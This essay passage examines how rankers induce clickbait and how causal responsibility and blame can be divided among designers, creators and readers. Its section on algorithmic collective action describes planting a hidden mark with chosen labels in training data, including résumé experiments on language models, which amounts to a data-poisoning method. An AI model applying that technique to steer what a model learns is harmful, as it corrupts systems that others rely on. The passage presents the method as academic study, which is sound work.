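An AI company can pay writers for the kind of text it wants, whereas a ranker rewards creators with exposure, and only for what it can measure. How much blame a designer deserves for clickbait therefore depends partly on whether a better score was available.

On the imaginary platform from the first section, whether such a score is possible depends on what the designer can see. If the designer can see quality and bait separately, cutting the weight on bait to 0 brings the reader's value back to 1. It also reduces the effort creators put into each post from 2.5 to 0.5.

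If the designer sees only clicks, the score has to be some weight *w* times *q* + 2*b*. Creators then choose *q* = *w* and *b* = 2*w*, and the reader gets

*q* − *b*/2 = *w* − *w* = 0.

A smaller weight on clicks reduces bait, but it reduces quality in the same proportion. A more complicated formula doesn't help either. As long as more clicks bring more exposure, creators will look for the easiest way to get them, which is always two units of bait for each unit of quality. The value is exactly zero only because of the numbers in this example, but a score based on clicks alone can never change the ratio of bait to quality. To change it, the designer needs another signal.

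### When honest effort is the best deal

Kleinberg and Raghavan work out in general when a score can produce the kind of effort its designer wants. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more visible features, and the score can depend only on those features.

Their main example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, or can cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Studying is the slower way to raise either score alone. But raising both scores by 2 points without studying would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If the grade is a weighted average of the two scores, studying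 raises it fastest whenever the test's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3.

If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour instead, the student could match the points from an hour of studying in 48 minutes, so no weights would make studying the better choice.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same test applies to any number of activities and features. A score that rewards higher features can get people to choose an activity if and only if people can't replace it with less total effort on other activities while keeping every feature at least as high. They also prove that whenever any such score works, a simple weighted sum does too. If no set of weights works, the designer should therefore look for new features, because a more complex formula won't help.

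Clicks fail this test because half a unit of bait draws as many clicks as a unit of quality. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where every unit of bait or quality takes the same effort, creators would give up quality altogether. Creators on the imaginary platform still produce some quality only because each additional unit of bait takes more effort than the last.

The model assumes that the designer knows how effort affects each feature and that people know how the score works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or don't know which features affect the outcome.

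### Knowing what causes quality

In the hiring example from the first section, rewarding open-source contributions helps if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled engineers merely contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that any method for designing scores that lead people to improve has to determine which is true. Suppose a program could take past data and either return such a score or report that none exists. An employer tells the program that applicants can change only their contributions. If contributing builds skill, the program returns a score. If skill leads people to contribute, extra contributions can't raise skill, so the program reports that no such score exists. The employer can therefore tell from the result whether contributing builds skill.

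Anyone who could always design good incentives could use that ability to find the direction of every causal link between the features. Past data alone generally can't reveal these directions.

Good scores can still be found, as Miller and colleagues say. A designer can run experiments or learn from how people adapt. Podimata describes work by Bechavod and colleagues in which a designer keeps retraining a model while people change their features to suit it. Over time, the model recovers the true effect of each feature. But this works only if the designer observes the true outcome. On the imaginary platform, retraining kept returning a weight of 2 on bait because the data contained clicks and not the reader's value.

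Rewarding an effect can also lead people to improve, so designers don't have to reward only causes. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding it leads students to learn if learning is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a score based entirely on an effect still brings improvement.

A feature can also do harm without anyone gaming it. One child welfare tool counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing when it estimates risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that families might avoid help they need so as not to look dangerous.

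### Rankers that ask people what they want

A platform can get another signal by asking its users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey answers to help rank short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the surveys appear at random in people's feeds, and users rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. According to Meta's figures, reported by Social Media Today, recommendations matched users' true interests 48.3 percent of the time before the surveys and more than 70 percent afterwards. Meta also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction.

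Surveys could help a great deal on the imaginary platform. Suppose they measure exactly how much value the reader gets, and the designer splits a total weight of 1 between clicks and survey answers.

| Weight on surveys | Quality | Bait | Reader's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The designer can keep some weight on clicks without encouraging bait, but surveys need four times as much.

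Real surveys are less exact. A video can match someone's interests and still waste their time, so answers to Meta's question may not identify all bait. Most viewers never answer, so the model has to predict what they would have said. That prediction is another learned objective, and creators can adapt to its mistakes as they do to those of any other ranker.

The results that Meta highlights concern viewers, so they don't show whether creators began making different videos. The same is true of two recent academic experiments. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month test of five alternative rankers during the 2024 US election. The organizers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to a control group. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a browser extension could reorder, add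 or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and that the researchers then measured participants' attitudes, well-being and behavior.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* covers a similar experiment with 1,256 people on X. Filtering out posts hostile to the other party or to democracy made participants feel less negative about that party. The effect was about as large as the usual change in the United States over three years.

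These experiments are good evidence that a ranker can choose better among existing posts. Like A/B tests, they could hardly have changed what people post, because nearly everyone else's feed stayed the same. The study of German newspapers, which found that they posted more political news after Facebook began favoring quality content, is closer to the evidence we need, but it counted posts and didn't assess their quality.

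Podimata's review of the theory similarly concludes that the whole field still needs a concrete domain where designers can apply these methods and compare them with others. A designer who adopts a survey-based ranker therefore can't be sure that creators will respond well. But after Meta's results, a large platform that ranks by clicks alone can't easily claim that it had no other signal.

### Who pays for a score that is hard to game?

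Sometimes the designer has no better signal and can only raise the threshold. The school in the first section wants families who already owned at least 100 books, but a family will buy up to 19 more to get in. The table assumes one family at each number of books.

| Cutoff | Families wrongly admitted | Useless books bought by families who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 0 |
| 110 | 9 | 55 |
| 119 | 0 | 190 |

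In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average amount of money or effort that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They start from the rule that would be most accurate if nobody adapted, and prove that any change that makes it more accurate after people adapt also raises the social burden.

They argue that designers should usually settle between the two extremes. In the table, a cutoff of 110 prevents more than half of the mistakes and requires less than a third of the useless books. They also suggest tightening a rule gradually, because people take time to learn how to game it. Their example is a group of self-published romance authors who used private chats to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

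The burden is heavier for some people than for others. Suppose a book costs some families 0.2 instead of 0.1. They will buy at most 9 books, so with a cutoff of 119, those who start with 100 to 109 books are rejected even though they qualify. A cutoff of 100 would have admitted them all without their buying anything.

A similar gap could arise in lending. In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap between what creditworthy black and white applicants must do to get a loan. The researchers assumed how hard it is to gain each extra point, so their calculations don't measure the gap's actual size.

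Podimata describes a result by Hu and colleagues in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs of adapting leaves everyone worse off, including the people who receive the subsidy.

However, a score that discourages gaming doesn't always burden honest people. Milli and colleagues assume that looking more qualified takes more effort, and that the effort is the same for people who look equally qualified. Bait doesn't fit these assumptions because it lets creators look good with little effort. Once the designer of the imaginary platform can detect bait and stops rewarding it, readers gain and creators do less work. Discouraging gaming burdens honest creators when the designer has to keep using a feature that people can fake and can only demand more of it. A platform in that position owes those creators an explanation of what it is asking them to do. If it could have measured something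 better, it is to blame for the extra burden.

### The slower side moves first

Most of these models assume that the designer announces a rule and people then respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts, and that the slower side leads.

Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week and an email company retrains its filter every few hours. Today's filter hardly matters to the spammers, because it will change soon after they do. They do best to write emails that will get past the retrained filter. In effect, the spammers move first and the company responds. If the company updated its filter only once a year, the spammers would have plenty of time to adapt to each version, and the company would be the one moving first.

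Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, and then log back on. They can do this because the algorithm reacts quickly.

A designer can sometimes do better by following than by leading. Zrnic and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, a common method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, both the designer and the people being scored can prefer that those people lead. Their result covers cases in which people change their features but not the true outcome.

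The imaginary platform shows how anticipation can help both sides. Suppose the designer now has a way to detect bait, and the ranker quickly lowers its weight on bait from 2 to 2 − *b*, where *b* is the average amount of bait in a post. A creator acting alone treats the weight as fixed and adds bait until *b* equals it, so everyone ends up at *b* = 1. If all creators acted together, they would take the ranker's reaction into account and maximize

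*b*(2 − *b*) − *b*²/2,

which gives *b* = 2/3. Their net gain from bait would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and the reader's value would also rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

For this to work, creators have to act together. Zrnic and colleagues treat everyone being scored as a single player, but one creator among millions has no reason to hold back, because doing so won't noticeably change the weight. The designer has some control over who leads because it decides how often to retrain, but retraining faster can't make creators cooperate.

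### When producers organize

Producers sometimes coordinate changes to their data to influence what a model learns, which is called algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small group can be enough to have this influence.

Suppose some creators add the same hidden mark to their videos and make sure that every marked video in the training data has the label "high quality." If the group makes up a share *α* of the data, and a share *ξ* of ordinary videos already contain the mark, then a model that fits the data perfectly will give the desired label to a newly marked video with a probability of at least

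1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

With *α* = 1 percent and *ξ* = 0.1 percent, that is about 90 percent. Among a million videos, the group has 10,000 marked ones and everyone else has only 990, so the group largely determines what the model learns about the mark. A smaller group can have the same effect if the mark is rarer.

Hardt and colleagues tested this by training language models to assign technical skill labels to almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it needed fewer than 100 altered résumés for near-perfect success. When it could change only the text, members who already had the desired label added the mark, and the group needed a few hundred altered résumés.

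Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that the more a platform's decisions affect people's income, the more those people can gain by organizing against it. For example, if promotion adds $100 to an item's earnings and the platform promotes marked items 90 percent of the time, each member gains at least $90 on average.

Organizing is harder in practice. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a group has to estimate its influence from limited data, which leads it to overestimate how many members it needs. Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100 percent when it acted alone to nearly 25 percent when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026)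 derives limits on success that a group can calculate from partial knowledge of what the others are doing.

A hidden mark doesn't make a video better, so using one to get the video promoted is gaming in the sense used here. Whether it is wrong is a separate question. Hardt and colleagues are thinking of gig workers who have little other influence over the platforms that set their pay. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling a system that judges them, whether or not they improve. But a freelancer who uses a mark to claim a skill she doesn't have is also misleading the client who hires her.

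A group would find it much harder to stop the imaginary platform from rewarding bait. Hardt and colleagues found that a group has to compete with the strongest other signal in the data, and bait does attract clicks. If 1 percent of creators gave it up, their posts would get fewer clicks, as the ranker predicts, and retraining would leave the weight at 2. The creators could far more easily train the ranker to favor a meaningless mark than to ignore bait. If the designer could detect bait, it could make the ranker ignore it by changing one number.

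## How can causal responsibility be divided?

By the simple causal test in the first section, the designer, the creators and the readers are all responsible for a page full of clickbait, because each could have prevented it. But the creators and the readers pass that test only as groups, since one creator among thousands makes no difference, and neither does one reader. We need a more careful test to say how much each party contributed.

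### When no single creator makes a difference

Suppose a feed turns sensational if the ranker rewards sensational posts and at least one of three creators supplies them. The ranker does reward them, and all three creators supply them. The feed would not have turned sensational without the ranker's reward, so the ranker is what lawyers call a but-for cause. If any one creator had stopped, the other two would have kept the feed sensational, so each can truthfully say that her posts changed nothing, even though the three together could have prevented the outcome.

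A structural causal model describes such a case with variables and equations. Let *R* be 1 if the ranker rewards sensational posts and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ record in the same way whether each creator supplies them. The feed is sensational if *F* = 1, where

*F* = min(*R*, max(*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃)).

To see what would have happened if the first creator had stopped, we set *C*₁ to 0, keep the other equations the same and recalculate *F*. *F* is still 1. If we set *R* to 0 instead, *F* falls to 0.

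The modeler must decide which facts to take as given, and those facts can't count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, suggests that lawyers may be making the same distinction when they treat lightning as the cause of a forest fire and oxygen as a condition. If the modeler takes readers' taste for clickbait as given, the analysis can't find readers responsible.

Halpern's models also exclude loops, but rankers and creators respond to each other. Using separate variables for each time period avoids the loop. For example, January's ranker affects February's posts, which affect March's ranker.

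### Counting a creator as a cause

*Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, defines a factor as an actual cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some other things been different. By this definition, all three creators' posts are causes. If the second and third creators had not supplied sensational posts, for example, the feed would have depended on the first creator's posts.

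The definition has to limit which other things may differ, or it would count too many things as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would otherwise have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw isn't a but-for cause, though most people would call it the cause. The definition counts her throw as a cause and excludes Billy's because his rock never hit the bottle.

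Similarly, if two creators post the same misleading story and the ranker shows only the first, the second creator's post misleads no one, though it would have if the first had not existed. The definition rules out the second creator as a cause only if the causal model records which post readers saw. If the model records only who posted, both creators count as causes.

Halpern later tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The new version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, no single creator is a cause of the sensational feed. The three creators' posts together are one cause, and each creator's posts are part of it. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani prove that a group's actions caused an outcome in this sense if and only if the group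 could have prevented it while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. The designer could have prevented the sensational feed alone, but the creators could have done so only together.

Legal scholars use the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The ranker's reward and any one creator's posts are together enough to make the feed sensational, but the reward alone is not, so each creator counts as a cause. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient." If someone drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison works, poisoning the tea and drinking it still seem sufficient for death, so the test appears to count the poisoning as a cause of death.

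### From causes to degrees

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no notion into a degree of responsibility,

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. The ranker is already decisive, so its degree is 1. A creator becomes decisive only if the other two stop, so each creator's degree is 1/3.

These degrees are not shares of a total. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, and the degrees add up to 6. In the feed example they add up to 2.

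Degrees of responsibility also depend on how the modeler groups people. If a single variable stands for ten of the eleven voters, changing that one variable can make the remaining vote decisive, so the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. On a platform where a million creators all post bait, one creator's degree is one millionth if the model lists everyone separately, but 1/2 if it groups all the others together.

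The formula is partly a convention. Halpern mentions a version in which each further change halves the degree, which would give each creator 1/4 instead of 1/3. Some experiments suggest that people judge responsibility roughly by the number of changes needed, while later ones suggest that they also consider how many ways a person could become decisive.

Chockler and Halpern worry that the formula ignores the size of each contribution. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. Their remedy is to weight each variable, but this also gives both people 1. The weights do help if either load alone would break the porch, giving degrees of 0.9 and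 0.1. The same reasoning applies to two creators, one with nine times the other's audience. The more popular creator would get nine times the degree of responsibility if either one's posts were enough to make the feed sensational, but the same degree if it took both.

### What each party expected

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what she believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

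The degree of blame for the designer of the sensational feed equals the probability it assigned, before launch, that at least one creator would supply such posts. If the designer put this probability at 20 percent, its degree of blame is 0.2, even though its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1.

A creator's blame depends on what she expected of her rivals. If she thought each of the other two had a 50 percent chance of posting sensational material, her blame is

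0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58.

If she was certain that both would, it is only 1/3. The formula therefore assigns a creator less blame the worse she thinks of the others. This is reasonable if she is right about them, but it also gives her a motive to think badly of them.

It therefore matters whose beliefs go into the formula. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is calculated from what the doctor should have known. It can also be calculated from what the doctor believed after the patient died. Facebook kept its ranking rule after learning that producers were changing their posts to suit it, and a designer who does this can no longer use the 20 percent estimate.

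Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so their "blame" is narrower than moral blame.

### Dividing a fixed total

Sometimes we want shares that add up to 1, for example to split the cost of repairing the harm. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first work out how much blame a group deserves, then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. In the simplest case, the parties join one at a time, and the party whose joining brings about the outcome gets all the responsibility for that order. A party's Shapley share is its average responsibility over all possible orders.

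In the feed example, the ranker comes first in a quarter of the orders, and the next creator to join completes the outcome. In the other orders, at least one creator joins before the ranker, so the ranker completes it. The ranker's share is therefore 3/4, and the three creators split the remaining 1/4 equally, for 1/12 each. With *n* creators, the ranker's share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99.9 percent with a thousand creators.

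The shares change if we treat the creators as one group or add the readers whose clicks trained the ranker to reward sensational posts. In the rows with readers, "ranker" means the designer's decision to train it on clicks, and we treat the readers as one group.

| Parties in the model | Ranker | All creators | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker, three separate creators | 3/4 | 1/4 | – |
| Ranker, creators as one group | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
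| Ranker, readers, three separate creators | 9/20 | 1/10 | 9/20 |
| Ranker, readers, creators as one group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The feed and the posts are the same in every row. A designer who wants to look less responsible can group the creators and add the readers, which cuts the designer's share from 3/4 to 1/3. The creators can reply that they are separate people and that readers only clicked on what they saw.

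Whether to treat people as a group should depend on whether they could have acted together. Friedenberg and Halpern started from the problem that the earlier definition of blameworthiness they build on misses cases where a group could easily have changed the outcome by coordinating. It is fair to treat three creators who know each other as a group because they could agree to stop, which a million strangers could not do.

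Readers can't coordinate either, but listing them separately barely changes their combined Shapley share. Suppose 1,001 readers all click, and the ranker learns to reward sensational posts if a majority click. Each reader's degree of responsibility is then 1/501, but with three separate creators, the readers' Shapley shares add up to about 44 percent, compared with 45 percent when they are treated as one group. Listing the creators separately reduces their total much more, because any one creator can replace the others, whereas hundreds of readers must click for the ranker to learn to reward sensational posts.

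### Why "90 percent due to the algorithm" doesn't leave 10 percent

On the imaginary platform from the first section, bait cut the reader's value from 1 to 0. Any one of three changes would restore all of it: removing the ranker's weight on bait, removing the creators' willingness to post it, or removing the readers' taste for it and then retraining the ranker. Measured this way, each party accounts for 100 percent of the loss, and the shares add up to 300 percent. The Shapley value gives each party a third, because the loss occurs only when all three factors are present.

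Partial changes work the same way. If the designer cut the weight on bait from 2 to 0.2, creators would reduce bait to 0.2 and the reader would get 0.9, so 90 percent of the loss would disappear. The reader would also get 0.9 if the weight stayed at 2 but creators refused to post more than 0.2 units of bait. So the algorithm and the creators are each responsible for 90 percent of the loss.

Shen estimates that removing the ranker's direct weight on slant would eliminate 90 percent of the removable slant in headlines. Even if accurate, this estimate describes what would happen if only the ranker changed, so the other 10 percent is not the newspapers' and readers' share. The estimate can help someone decide whether to change the ranker, but dividing the cost of the harm requires a rule like the Shapley value, and anyone using that rule has to defend their choice of parties to include.

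### Compared with what?

All these calculations compare what happened with an alternative that did not happen. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020) apply degrees of responsibility and blame to failed team plans in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. A team's plan sets out what each member was supposed to do. Designers and creators share no such plan, so someone has to choose the alternative, and that choice can determine how responsibility is divided.

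The table compares the imaginary platform's click-based ranker, which gives the reader 0, with several alternatives. A newest-first feed gives every post the same exposure, so creators who work only for exposure would make no effort. Others might still produce half a unit of quality because they enjoy the work.

| Alternative to the click-based ranker | Quality | Bait | Reader's value | Loss due to the ranker |
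|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by quality | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Newest first, creators who enjoy the work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Newest first, creators who want only exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No platform, readers do something worth 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No platform, readers have nothing else to do | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The click-based ranker produces 2 units of bait and every alternative produces none, so the ranker causes bait whichever baseline we choose. Whether it also makes readers worse off depends on the baseline. A critic may compare it with a quality ranking while the company compares it with a newest-first feed, and the two can then disagree about the harm even if they agree on every fact about the platform.

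One way to choose a baseline is to ask what is normal. Halpern notes that what people consider normal affects what they call a cause. But normal practice changes, as it did when Twitter gave up its newest-first timeline. If the baseline is whatever most platforms do, a designer who copies the rest of the industry counts as having caused nothing, and fewer companies count as responsible for a harmful ranking as it becomes more common.

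The best ranker a designer could reasonably have built is a better baseline for judging the designer than a quality ranking, which may be too demanding a standard for a designer who sees only clicks. In that case, no choice of weight on clicks would help the reader, so the designer's choice caused no loss. But if the designer could reasonably have obtained a better signal, such as survey answers, then the designer caused the loss from ignoring it.

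### When people act in turn

The feed example assumes that everyone chooses at once. On a real platform, creators watch the ranker before they choose, and then even the more careful definitions of cause can give misleading answers. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only if a bodyguard has already put an antidote in it. The victim survives. By Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote caused the survival, because the poison would have killed the victim without it. But the assassin would not have used the poison if the antidote had not been there. Similarly, a platform could claim credit for blocking posts that people wrote only to test its filter.

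Ideas about what is normal can deal with this case, but Triantafyllou and colleagues give other cases that those ideas can't deal with. They propose a definition that takes account of what people knew when they acted. In simulations of a card game, correcting for two such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method.

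In an earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), the same three researchers asked what a fair division of blame should look like when people make a series of decisions. They measure the total loss as the gap between what the group achieved and the best it could have achieved together. Four of the properties they consider are these:

- The blame adds up to the whole loss.
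- People who contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- People who contribute nothing get none.
- Nobody gets more blame for choosing something that leads to an equal or better result, given what the others do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method has all four properties. The Shapley value has the first three, so it must sometimes penalize people for doing better.

For example, suppose a designer can either choose a ranker that filters posts heavily or trust creators and choose one that filters less. The table shows the value of each ranker to readers.

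| | Creators post bait | Creators post honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering ranker | 2 | 3 |
| Trusting ranker | 1 | 10 |

The creators post bait, so the filtering ranker is the better choice, because readers get 2 instead of 1. But the designer's Shapley blame is 3.5 with the filtering ranker and only 0.5 with the trusting one. With the trusting ranker, the creators could have raised the value to 10 on their own, so nearly all the blame falls on them. With the filtering ranker, they could have raised it only to 3.

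The simplest alternative is to blame each party for the improvement it could have made alone, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution. They also propose a compromise called average participation, in which they take the improvement each possible group could have made, divide it equally among the members who matter to the outcome, and average the results.

| Method | Designer's blame, filtering | Designer's blame, trusting | Total blame, filtering (loss 8) | Total blame, trusting (loss 9) |
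|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average participation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3 | 6.3 |

Marginal contribution and average participation both reward the better choice. Marginal contribution leaves most of the loss unassigned in one case and assigns more than the whole loss in the other. It also assigns no responsibility to the three creators of the sensational feed, because none of them could have changed anything alone. Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but it leaves part of the loss unexplained.

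The right method therefore depends on the purpose of assigning blame. A regulator who wants designers to choose better rankers should avoid the Shapley value, while someone dividing a fixed bill may need it. In both cases, the framework assumes that everyone is working toward the same goal. Designers and creators have different goals, so using value to readers as the shared goal is a judgment about what designers and creators owe readers.

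Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider cases where the evaluator doesn't know exactly how people behaved. They suggest that nobody should get more blame because of this uncertainty, so their method gives each party the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. This sensibly protects an individual creator, but it would also give a company that controls the evidence about its own ranker a reason to keep that evidence secret.

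### When part of the outcome was unavoidable

A feed may end up sensational even with a careful designer and well-meaning creators, because some news is sensational. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Mu and Najib extend Shapley shares to outcomes that depend partly on chance. They divide only the avoidable part, which is the probability of the outcome given what people did minus the lowest probability those people could have achieved together.

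In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20 percent chance of failing to stop. The second would have had a 60 percent chance. The cars crash only if neither stops, so if both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent. Braking would therefore have reduced the chance of a crash by 88 percentage points, and this reduction is divided between the cars. The first car gets 64 points and the second gets 24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash.

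The same calculation works for a feed. Suppose it is certain to turn sensational if nobody tries to prevent it. If only the designer tries, the chance falls to 30 percent. If only the creators try, it falls to 80 percent, because some of them won't cooperate. If both try, it falls to 24 percent. When neither tries, the designer's responsibility is 0.63 and the creators' is 0.13. In the Shapley example above, the designer and a group of creators split the responsibility equally because either could have prevented the outcome for certain. Here the designer gets almost five times as much as the creators because its efforts would have been more effective.

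Mu and Najib also let each party weigh its reward against the responsibility it would bear, and they give a method for finding choices that no party would want to change. A designer could in principle use this method to work out how heavily creators, or the company itself, would have to weigh responsibility before bait stopped being worthwhile.

Mu and Najib wrongly claim that a party's responsibility can't fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, provided the broader outcome was avoidable. Suppose a ranker that rewards bait always produces a sensational feed, while the only alternative produces a dull feed 90 percent of the time and a good one otherwise. If the designer chooses to reward bait, its responsibility for a sensational feed is 1, because the alternative would never have produced one. Its responsibility for a feed that is sensational or dull is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because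 the alternative would probably have produced a dull one. A company accused of making its feed sensational could therefore reduce its responsibility from 1 to 0.1 by persuading people to talk about "bad content" instead.

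## Does a producer's free choice relieve the designer?

When we measure degrees or shares of causal responsibility, we treat a creator's decision like any other cause. Many people think a decision is different. They would say that the creator is responsible for her clickbait because nobody made her post it. A designer can offer this defense even while admitting that the feed would have been better without its ranker.

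Suppose three people use a platform that ranks posts by predicted clicks. A science writer reports accurately but now writes headlines that hold back the main finding, because plain headlines no longer reach anyone. Another creator has studied the ranker and invents a health scare because he expects it to spread. A reader clicks on the scare out of curiosity. All three acted freely in the everyday sense, but the designer can't use each choice equally well as an excuse.

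### Opportunity or inducement?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the defense its classic form. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their view that a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second means to exploit the situation and isn't working with the first. For example, a waiter who puts a knife on a table hasn't caused the stabbing that someone else commits with it, even though it couldn't have happened without the knife. People do tend to judge this way, and Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the weight that Hart and Honoré give to choice.

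Honoré defends the limit in *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). Without it, he argues, a student's exam success would belong equally to every parent, teacher and doctor who made it possible, and nobody's achievements or failures would be distinctly their own.

But Hart and Honoré allow two exceptions, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* explains. One is inducement, where one person gives another a reason to act, for instance by bribing or persuading him. The other is providing an opportunity that people are known to exploit often, such as leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts.

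A feed that shows the newest posts first gives creators an opportunity and little more. A ranker that learns from clicks also gives them a reason to seek clicks, because it rewards clicks with exposure. The designer therefore induced the science writer to write headlines that get more clicks. It is less clear whether the designer induced the invented health scare, because the designer offered a reward without asking for lies. Similarly, officials in colonial India who offered a bounty on cobras induced people to hand in dead ones, which gave breeders an opportunity.

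If the scare falls under opportunity, the designer's responsibility depends on what people knew at the time. The first company to rank by clicks might have been surprised by what creators did, but Facebook could not claim to be surprised once its own staff had recorded the effect.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were asking the wrong question. *Novus Actus and Beyond* develops his view that the more a response could be expected, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is fully voluntary. The strength of the stimulus also matters. When a slight stimulus is enough to make someone act, his own character explains most of what he does, but an act that only a strong stimulus would have produced is partly attributable to whoever supplied it.

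The science writer wrote plain headlines until her audience disappeared, so the designer is responsible for much of the change in her headlines. The second creator needed hardly any push, but the designer could easily have expected someone like him. If each of 1,000 creators independently has a 1 percent chance of responding to the reward by inventing a scare, the chance that at least one will do so is above 99.99 percent. The designer can therefore be almost certain of the result even if each creator acts freely and unpredictably.

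The designer isn't responsible for everything creators do. Honoré describes a theory on which people are responsible only for outcomes they made substantially more likely. Someone who wrongly delays a passenger isn't responsible if the passenger takes a later plane and it crashes, because the delay didn't make a crash more likely. A ranker that rewards clicks does make misleading headlines more likely, so its designer can be responsible for them. But if copied posts do no better than original ones, the ranker doesn't make plagiarism more likely, and a plagiarist can't blame the designer.

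### When no one wrote the rule

A designer might also say that no one at the company decided to reward bait, because the ranker learned to do that from clicks. Matthias (2004) argued more generally in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently, and that makers gradually lose this knowledge and control when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

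One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted or prevented this, so he concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He calls this a responsibility gap.

Matthias grants that the designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. He also says a maker might be responsible for selling these elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

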